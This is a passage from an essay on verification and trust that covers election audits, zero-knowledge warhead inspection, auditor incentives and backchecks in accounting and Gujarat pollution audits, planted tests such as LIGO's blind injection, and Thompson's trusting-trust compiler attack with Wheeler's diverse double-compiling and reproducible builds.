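Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check the custody of the ballots first, and warn that an audit without convincing evidence on this point "might be mere theater". Boulder had accepted 98,943 mail ballots and 1,480 cast in person, which add up to the 100,423 in its manifest and scanner records. That comparison would reveal ballots that someone had added or removed, but not ballots swapped one for one. To rule out a swap, the public has to rely on seals, logs and the people watching the containers. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot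 Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) notes that officials conventionally count the ballots in each batch by hand for the manifest, because taking the number from a machine would mean trusting its software again.

Another weakness of machine-printed ballots is that only the voter can catch some printing errors. In Georgia's May 2026 primary, each ballot showed the voter's choices in words and in a QR code that the scanners read. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) reports that election workers audited the words, so they could have caught a code that didn't match. But they couldn't have caught a wrong name that the machine printed in both forms. Rivest assumed that enough voters would check their ballots, but Lindeman and Stark were less confident and preferred ballots that voters mark themselves.

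Colorado's audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025). That is good evidence about the scanners, but it does not show how well the audits would catch a wrong winner, since there may never have been one. Voters who want assurance that the audits would catch one have to rely on the mathematics and on the custody of the paper ballots.

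Even a well-run audit may not persuade everyone. Cris Feldman, a lawyer who has defended Democratic candidates in election disputes, told Houston Public Media that he did not expect the Texas audit to change the result. He was more concerned about whether officeholders would respect the audit or use it to spread doubt. Even when an audit gives honest doubters a good reason to accept defeat, a politician who gains from rejecting the result can still do so.

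### The inspector's fear and the host's

Arms agreements between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that inspectors can find and count. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or waiting to be taken apart would require inspectors to check whether the object in a closed container is really a warhead.

The inspector fears that the host country will present a fake warhead and keep the real one. The host fears that any measurement good enough to expose a fake will also reveal the warhead's design, which other countries could copy.

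Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that an inspector could extract the secret data, while the host could make a harmless object register as a warhead. Even if both sides built the device together, it would probably stay at the host's site between inspections, where the host could tamper with it. Each side would have to prove that complicated electronics contain nothing hidden, a task election officials avoid when their voting systems are software-independent.

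The inspection device could check only a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host would know exactly what a fake needs to pass. Comparing the object with a warhead known to be genuine is a stricter test, but it requires more detailed and therefore more secret data.

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak looked for a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, an interactive proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Their paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random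 number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals.

If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket already held 412, Bob finds 442 in both buckets. He learns that the bags hold the same number, but not how many of the 442 marbles came from each bag. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets to hide a difference, there was only a one-in-ten chance that it would be the remaining pair.

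### A reading with no features

In 2014 the three researchers published a version for warheads, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a small-scale test of it. The host fires a beam of neutrons through the object at a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors behind them would normally register fewer, producing a picture of the weapon much like an X-ray.

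To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector beforehand to make up for the neutrons a genuine warhead would block. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 counts. If a genuine warhead lets through 500 neutrons at the first position and 900 at the second, the host preloads 700 counts on the first detector and 300 on the second. Both detectors then finish at about 1,200, the total they would have shown with nothing in the beam. The random scatter around 1,200 is also the same as it would be with no object there, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. But if a fake lets through 650 neutrons at the first position, that detector finishes at 1,350.

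The host could still cheat by preparing detectors to suit the fake. The inspector can't examine the detectors first, as Bob examined the buckets, because their preloaded counts are a negative image of the warhead and would reveal information about its design. Instead, the host prepares one set of detectors for the test object and another for a reference warhead, which the inspector might have chosen herself from those on active missiles. She then decides at random which set to use on which object.

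If both objects are genuine, the sets are interchangeable. A host with a fake needs one set that suits the fake and another that suits the reference, and the inspector has a one in two chance of matching each set with the wrong object. The host's chance of getting a fake through five rounds is about 3%. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after the fifth round.

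Philippe and colleagues calculated the host's chance of cheating successfully with larger groups of objects. With one reference and nine test objects, the host's best plan is to present either one fake or nine, with a matching number of false detector sets. The chance that the inspector then pairs every false set with a fake is one in ten. With five fakes, there would be 252 ways to distribute the false sets, and only one would work for the host. Assuming that a wrong pairing escapes notice 10% of the time, the host's best chance is 19%, and a second round cuts it to about 4%. The host also risks revealing secrets, because a false set used with a real warhead leaves a pattern that may reveal part of the design.

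The detectors could be rigged, so the design avoids electronics. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host makes the tubes, but the inspector chooses which to use and can take others home to test before the host preloads any. After the inspection, she can have some of the used tubes cleared of bubbles and exposed to neutrons again. The host can watch everything she does, and she is allowed to see only the bubble counts.

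### Tests with metal cubes and neutron filters

Philippe and colleagues built a row of seven detectors at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. A pattern identical to the reference gave a flat reading, within the expected scatter. They easily detected patterns that had left and right reversed, an extra steel cube, or a steel cube missing. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a reading at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so whether the fake failed would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed on. The team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

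The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Computer simulations in the three researchers' earlier paper had suggested that a related design could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, or the replacement of plutonium with lead.

Other researchers have tried to hide the design by putting a filter in the beam. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates this with slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb strongly at particular energies. The detector registers the combined effect of the warhead part and the filter, so the inspector can compare two objects without seeing either one alone. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a follow-up experiment and uses its measurements to simulate what an inspector could learn about a weapon's core.

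All these methods show that an object matches the reference, not that the reference is a warhead. If the host swapped the reference for a dummy while it was being taken to the test site, every identical dummy would pass. The inspector therefore has to guard the reference as closely as election officials guard ballots.

### The dice come last

Both checks depend on the party being checked committing to its evidence before anyone makes the random choice. If Boulder's officials had known which 289 cards the auditors would draw, they could have corrected those 289 records and left any others false. If a warhead's owner knew how the inspector would pair the detectors with the warheads, the owner could prepare a false set of detectors for the fake warhead.

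Publishing a hash of their records lets election officials prove that they have not edited the file since. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single vote, and it is useful only if it appears before the dice roll. Georgia's secretary of state posted one on Twitter on 28 May 2026, the day of the state's dice roll. In *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), the secretary's office later invited readers to compare the code with the published tallies.

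*SOBA* (2011), a design for election audits, specifies that officials must also select the seed only once. An official who could secretly discard unwelcome seeds would have the same advantage as a researcher who hides failed tests.

Elections have many doubters, so it helps if several of them take part in choosing the seed. In Georgia, 20 participants each rolled a die. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, the four people present each contributed two digits. In Pennsylvania in November 2026, all ten people who rolled dice worked for the department that oversees the state's elections, although the public could watch on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). A suspicious viewer would have had better evidence if members of her own party had rolled some of the dice.

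A warhead inspection has to convince only the inspector, so the inspector can make the random choice alone. An honest host has no reason to object, because every pairing gives the same flat reading. But as with the two-ball test, an absent third country would have to trust the inspector's report of the result.

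## Who checks the checkers?

A check moves trust from the author of a claim to the person who carries out the check. Voters who doubt a scanner can rely on an audit, but few watch the auditors read the ballots. If they ask a second person to check the auditors, they have to trust that person. The Roman satirist Juvenal raised the problem when he asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observed that the question seems to call for endless layers of guards, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

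Checking the checkers can add relatively little work, because a second checker need not repeat everything the first one did. Suppose auditors carry out 100 audits, a second team repeats a random fifth of them, a third team repeats a fifth of the second team's work, and so on. The second team does 20 audits, the third does four, and all the later teams together do one, so even an endless chain of these repeats, or backchecks, would add only 25 audits. If an auditor falsified 15 reports, each with a one in five chance of a backcheck, there would be less than a 4% chance that none of them would be backchecked.

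Extra layers of checking help only if the checkers are independent. A second team with the same reason to lie as the first, often money, makes the result no more reliable.

### Checkers whom the client hires

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and an outside auditor has to say whether they are fair. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts from investors before going bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had approved the accounts every year. Andersen also sold consulting to Enron, so it stood to lose two sources of income if it refused to approve them. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

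The Enron case shows that Andersen had a motive, but one failure cannot show how often such a motive distorts a verdict. The evidence on credit-rating agencies is more systematic. These agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities then lost much of their value.

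*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency where a business-oriented team issued ratings and a separate team monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies cannot explain the gap.

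In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit-rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. A borrower could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to a more generous agency. Outside evaluators whom AI developers pay to test their models face a similar temptation to be lenient so that clients come back.

### An overseer for the auditors

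Until 2002, American auditing firms reviewed one another's work. After Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets auditing standards and can punish auditing firms. It inspects those with at least 100 listed clients annually and the rest at least once every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

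*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested whether investors found company accounts more believable under the new system. If they did, a given surprise in a company's profits should move its share price further. The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with companies whose auditors were not. The response grew by almost 20%, so news that would once have moved a share price by 5% now moved it by about 6%. This measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong. Gipper and Leuz had held posts at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

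Other researchers looked at the audits themselves. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments barred it from inspecting them. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients who manipulated their reported profits less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* assesses auditors by measures such as how likely a client was to correct its accounts later, and finds that the board's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones. It finds no evidence that the firms' old reviews of one another did.

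The board therefore seems to have improved on what it replaced, but somebody has to check the board too. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, which comes mainly from a fee on listed companies and brokers. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (SEC, 2026). Later that month it named four members, including a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the auditing firm Ernst & Young. In November the board set its 2027 budget at $350 million, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

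In August 2026 the board published unusually good results for the four largest audit firms. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, whether or not the accounts were wrong. They found this fault in 26% of the audits they inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, put the odds of such a fall happening by chance at one in 14,000. He calculated that the trend since 2022 would have led to 17% in 2025.

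Kramer suspected that the board or the SEC had removed some of the inspectors' findings, but he called this speculation. The firms may instead have improved, as they had the year before, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits. Ernst & Young's rate fell the most, from 28% to 5%, and Kramer wanted confirmation that its former staff at the board and the SEC had kept out of any challenge the firm made. The law keeps draft reports and challenges to them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. An independent team could re-inspect a random sample of the same audits to find out whether the inspectors had missed or dropped many faults.

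### A two-year experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried backchecks of this kind on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an auditing firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could disqualify a dishonest auditor. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

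In 2009 the four economists worked with the regulator to assign half of the eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system at random. After they had removed factories that turned out not to need an audit, 233 factories remained in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
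- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

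Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories in the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across eight air and water pollutants.

| System | According to the colleges | According to the auditors | Difference |
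|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the old system tended to report figures just under the limit, presumably because these attracted little attention. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. In the new system, 39% of auditors' readings were in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges', so some auditors were still understating pollution.

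The same auditing firms told the truth more often when they had less to gain from lying, so the higher fee did not simply attract more honest auditors. Of the 34 firms, 15 worked in both systems during the second year, and nine firms had done so in the first. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one.

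About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, since the worst polluters made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for the most extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty factories raised the average under the old system, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

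### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system received all of them. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not have tested each change separately and got a clear answer. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients despite the backchecks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

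Some evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while reports in the old system stayed flat. But the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that season might explain the jump. Backchecks also seem to have helped on their own. Auditors whose work at a factory in the old system had recently been backchecked became more accurate at other factories in that system, apparently because they realised the colleges might check there too.

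More frequent inspections by the regulator achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment, in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited more factories for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought that a penalty was still too many steps away from an inspection to worry the factories much.

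The Gujarat experiment also left the colleges unchecked. They had little reason to lie, since the researchers hired them and they never audited these factories themselves, but Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits, but that estimate relied on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

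### Guards who gain from honesty

Hurwicz thought Juvenal's question too pessimistic, but he argued that rules still need someone to enforce them. Economists often design rules so that no participant can gain by changing only her own choice, and some call such rules self-enforcing. Hurwicz disagreed because this argument considers only the choices that the rules allow, and a factory owner who bribes an auditor is making a choice outside them. A theory of institutions should therefore account for what the enforcers want too.

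On this view, a chain of guards can stop at anyone who gains more from honesty than from corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher officials eventually organised a sting and had the corrupt staff arrested. They may have been no more virtuous than the people they caught, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can serve the same role by removing an official who tolerates corruption. Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, have enough power to correct others and ethical standards that rule out taking bribes, though he conceded that they may be rare.

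Each of these guards needs evidence. Voters cannot punish the SEC for weakening inspection reports if the law prevents them from learning whether it did. A career-minded official may also gain more by keeping a scandal quiet, especially if her own department would take the blame. Hurwicz showed that a chain of guards can end, but he did not claim that it always would.

### Asking a worker to shirk

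A monitor may be lazy as well as corrupt. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman examined how an employer can get a monitor to pay attention when only the monitor knows whether he did. Rahman proposed making the monitor responsible for discovering something the employer already knows.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Bob can skip the counting and say that everything matches if she pays him a flat wage, or report missing money if she pays a bonus for finding it. So Ann sometimes secretly takes cash from the till herself. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting no mismatch on the others, so he has to count to know which answer will earn his wage.

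Rahman applies the same idea to a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Suppose watching Friday for a day costs Robinson effort worth $10 to him. On 90 days out of 100, the employer asks Friday to work. On the other ten, chosen at random, she secretly asks him to shirk. Robinson earns $20 for correctly reporting that Friday worked and $180 for correctly reporting that he shirked, and nothing for a wrong report. Over 100 days, his choices come to this:

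| What Robinson does | Pay on working days | Pay on shirking days | Cost of watching | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and tells the truth | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| Never looks, always reports work | $1,800 | $0 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Never looks, always reports shirking | $0 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |

Robinson would also earn about $1,800 by guessing at random, so he does best by watching. Friday has a reason to work too, because the employer pays him only if she asked him to work and Robinson confirms that he did.

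Under this scheme the employer loses ten days of Friday's work, and she can reduce that loss only by offering a larger reward for spotting a shirking day. To make watching worthwhile, the reward has to exceed the $10 cost of watching divided by the share of days on which Friday shirks. That is $100 if he shirks on 10% of days and $1,000 if he shirks on 1%. Rahman points out that she could avoid the lost work by secretly giving Friday a harmless instruction instead, such as to change the colour of his socks.

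Robinson might find an easier way of watching that nobody could distinguish from the proper one. If it gives the same reports as proper watching whatever Friday does, it reveals just as well whether he works, and the employer has no reason to object. If it ever gives different reports, she can design a reward that makes it unprofitable. Rahman proved that this reasoning does not have to go on forever when people have only a finite number of options. The employer only has to detect departures from her instructions that would let Friday shirk unnoticed.

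Collusion is a more serious weakness. Friday can tell Robinson his secret instruction, and then neither has to make an effort. Rahman replied that neither would lose anything if they both kept quiet, but this will do little to reassure an employer who suspects that they are friends. The scheme also depends on who sets the secret instructions. If Friday owned the business and set his own, he could do the opposite of what he had planned and avoid paying Robinson.

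### Planted tests

Many organisations already use versions of Ann's trick. In a planted test, someone secretly inserts a known error or false signal to see whether the checkers find it. Airport security suits such tests because a supervisor cannot tell by watching whether a screener staring at an X-ray screen is inspecting the bags or daydreaming. Rahman notes that the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, has superimposed pictures of bombs on screeners' displays and sent testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons. The pictures test whether a screener is paying attention. The hidden weapons also test whether the machine shows the object and whether staff then search the right bag.

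A planted test for corruption has to include a temptation. An auditor who takes bribes may report honestly on a factory that offers none, so a planted factory that only exceeded the limit would not expose him. Rahman cites accounts of police departments whose investigators dropped wallets of marked money near randomly selected patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount, and set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand payment for protection.

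The best-known planted test in science took place in 2010. Physicists at the LIGO and Virgo observatories, in the United States and Italy, were looking for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that nobody had yet detected directly. They had agreed that a few selected members could secretly add false signals to the data. According to LIGO, these members could insert "zero, one, or maybe more" and would record what they had done in a sealed envelope. Because there might be no false signals at all, nobody could safely dismiss a promising signal as a test.

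On 16 September 2010, the software picked up a strong signal within a minute or so of its apparent arrival. It looked like the waves from two very dense objects spiralling into each other. According to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*, the physicists alerted several robotic telescopes and the Swift space telescope, which searched the sky for an afterglow. They then spent months analysing the signal and writing a paper. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog "GW event"!*, the collaboration had just approved the paper when its leaders revealed, at a meeting in California in March 2011, that the signal was fake. The physicists had passed the test, although the people who planted the signal had mistakenly used outdated software, which reversed the signal in one of the data streams.

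Such tests can make checkers doubt real discoveries. When the detectors recorded the first real gravitational wave in September 2015, one physicist initially concluded that somebody had planted it without warning, he recalled in LIGO's *New Territory*. His mistake did little harm, because the team could ask the people responsible for such tests. An airport screener who assumes that every bomb on his screen is a drill could make a far worse mistake by letting a real one through.

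One success is also weak evidence of how often a checker fails. The 2010 exercise showed that the physicists could find one strong signal, but they might have missed a weaker one. Even a screener who finds ten planted bombs out of ten could be missing quite a few, since someone who misses 26% of bombs would still find all ten about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that he misses fewer than 1%, his supervisors would need about 300 tests without a miss, and the planted bombs would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

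### Where the chain can end

Hurwicz suggested that the guards could watch each other in a circle. The first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third, so every guard is watched. But Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard would make him honest, and three guards who are friends can agree to split the treasure.

Before 2002, American audit firms checked one another in this way. A firm that criticised a competitor harshly could expect the same in its own review, which may be why the reviews revealed so little about quality. Mutual checking works better when the checkers want different results. In Boulder's election audit, each team included members of both main parties, so a Republican who misread a ballot in her party's favour would have had a Democrat beside her with good reason to object. Checkers can also test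 one another by planting errors in each other's work, provided they gain something from exposing a rival.

The chain can also end with a check that is easy enough for anyone to repeat. Someone who distrusts both Anthropic and Valsorda about the origin of the cryptographic seeds can run the calculation herself, without first finding an honest expert. Suppose 1,000 people rely on a result, and each independently has a 1% chance of repeating the check. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If the check is so laborious that each person has only a 0.1% chance of repeating it, the chance that nobody does rises to 37%. These figures also assume that people do not skip the check because they expect someone else to do it.

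The check must also remain repeatable. Anyone can rerun a proof or a calculation years later, but nobody can resample the waste water that a Gujarat factory released last year, so people living downstream have to trust whoever measured it at the time.

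## What if the person designing the check is among those it must catch?

Ken Thompson received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on the Unix operating system. In his award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he argued that nobody should simply trust him and warned against code from "companies that employ people like me".

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs. A compiler is itself an executable, which an earlier compiler translated from source code. Thompson showed that a compiler can carry a hidden change that appears nowhere in its source code and can survive a rebuild from clean source, so reviewers could read every line and find nothing wrong. He had tried this on colleagues at Bell Labs. According to *Running the “Reflections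 on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), they noticed something odd only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

A check is self-referential when the person who designs or runs it is among those it should catch. A compiler's developers, for example, usually decide how to build and test it, and are also best placed to tamper with it. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting a statement that it was free of malicious code. That takes users back to judging programmers by reputation, which is little help when the programmers are the suspects.

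### Compiling the compiler twice

The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a remedy from a short note that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes how a tester can check whether a compiler contains anything its source code does not account for.

Suppose a company publishes a compiler, Alpha, along with what it says is Alpha's source code. The tester also has Beta, a compiler for the same programming language, written by people with no connection to the company. She proceeds as follows:

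1. She compiles Alpha's source code with Alpha. The result should be an exact copy of Alpha. If it isn't, something she has not controlled, such as the date, is affecting the output, and she has to fix that first. A tampered compiler can pass this step too, because it may copy its hidden change.
2. She compiles the same source code with Beta, which gives her a new compiler, Gamma. Gamma's 0s and 1s will differ from Alpha's, because Beta translates in its own way, but Gamma should do the same job.
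3. She compiles the same source code once more, this time with Gamma.
4. She compares the result with Alpha, bit by bit.

To explain why the two should match, Wheeler imagines a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. Alpha and Gamma are also two translations of one program, whose output is executables. Given the same source code, they should therefore produce the same executable. Alpha produced a copy of itself in the first step, so Gamma should produce a copy of Alpha.

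If Alpha contains a hidden change, the change cannot get into Gamma or anything Gamma produces, because the tester did not use Alpha to make either, so the comparison will fail. This version of the test assumes that the company compiled Alpha with Alpha, which is common. If the company used an older or different compiler, the tester compiles that compiler's source code in the second step.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. Two were small compilers for the language Lisp, one uncorrupted and one deliberately corrupted. Both produced exactly the same code from an ordinary program for calculating factorials, so someone using them for everyday work might not have noticed a difference. Diverse double-compiling reproduced the uncorrupted compiler exactly and showed that the corrupted one did not match its source. Wheeler also got the method to work on GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

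### What the tester still has to trust

Wheeler requires only justified confidence that Beta does nothing to distort this particular test. Beta may otherwise be a bad compiler, or even a harmful one. The tester also does not need to know which of the two compilers is suspect. If the files match, either both compilers are clean or both carry the same change.

A worst-case author would therefore tamper with Beta as well, to exactly the same effect. Wheeler thought the tester had the advantage, because the author would have to tamper in advance with every compiler she might choose. She could choose one older than Alpha, write a simple one herself and keep it secret, or repeat the test with several. She loses this advantage if Alpha's developers choose Beta for her, since they could recommend a compiler they had also altered.

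An attacker has to tamper with both compilers to survive the comparison, but would need to tamper with only one if programmers used Beta for everything. Beta may also be slow or lack features that programmers need.

The tester also relies on her computers, on the program that compares the files, and on Beta to interpret the source code as Alpha's developers intended. She has shown only that Alpha corresponds to its source code. That code may openly contain something harmful, so someone still has to read it. Wheeler formally proved that matching files establish this correspondence if his assumptions hold. Testers can rarely prove those assumptions, so he described a pass in practice as "more like a legal" proof than a mathematical one.

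Programs written separately can still share mistakes. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers work separately from the same specification. When one program failed on a particular input, the others were more likely than chance would predict to fail on it too, perhaps because some parts of a specification are hard for everyone. Wheeler replied that two teams are very unlikely to insert the same elaborate hidden change by accident. That is convincing for deliberate tampering, but two compilers could still contain the same unintentional bug and pass the check.

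### Rebuilding what users download

Most people download software as an executable and take the publisher's word that it came from the published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same executable, down to the last bit. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and compare their copy with the publisher's.

The match must be exact, because a single differing bit can make a secure program insecure. Getting an exact match takes work, since a compiler may record when and where it ran. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, cite a catalogue of 422 known causes of mismatches. Timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and folder names for 16%.

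The developers of Bitcoin's main program made it reproducible in 2011, so that users could check that nobody had altered it to steal their money. The Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online, followed two years later. In May 2026, Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of software packages, introduced a rule that its next release would exclude new packages that could not be reproduced and updates that made an existing package irreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Over 98% of rebuilds for that release had succeeded, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

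Reproducibility protects users only if someone rebuilds the software. Drexel and colleagues found few independent rebuilders, most of them run by the project that promotes reproducible builds. The researchers set up another for the operating system Arch Linux, running part of it on a refurbished PC, and found a fault affecting 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool for obtaining website security certificates. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer has independently checked over 2,672 builds of the tools for the programming language Go, and that every one matched.

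If all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, they will get the same compromised executable, so their agreement won't show that it is safe. Diverse double-compiling can detect this. Programmers are also working on bootstrappable builds, which start from the smallest possible executable, ideally from nothing but code a person can read.

### "Do not trust me, including on this"

Thompson's warning seems to undermine itself. Readers who believe it are trusting him about whether to trust him, while readers who don't believe it seem to have no reason to follow it. The same puzzle arises whenever a researcher says "do not trust me, including on this".

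People can assess a proposed check without trusting the person who proposes it. Suppose a programmer says she may be dishonest and asks others to compile her source code with a compiler she did not choose, then compare the files. They can ignore her testimony about herself and still work out whether her proposal would expose a hidden change, just as a shopper can recognize that counting her change is good advice even when it comes from a known liar.

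A dishonest speaker may recommend a check that she already knows how to pass, so the listener should treat her as the worst-case author and ask how she could pass it. Someone other than the speaker should make any choices the check leaves open, such as which compiler to use as Beta. Listeners who cannot assess a check have to rely on someone who can, but they can pick that person themselves.

An invitation to check is weak evidence of honesty, because an honest researcher and a clever fraud are both likely to make one. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, once broke into his colleagues' computers and read highly sensitive files. He then grew nervous and reported what he had done, pretending that he had meant to expose a weakness in the system. The trick worked, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's inquiry into his case, *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

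### Why an honest researcher should want to be checked

An honest researcher knows she is not lying, but she cannot show it, because a skilled liar would look and sound the same. If one in ten people in her position would cheat and her colleagues cannot tell which, they should be only 90% confident in her, however honest she is. Passing a sound check would give them a better reason to believe her.

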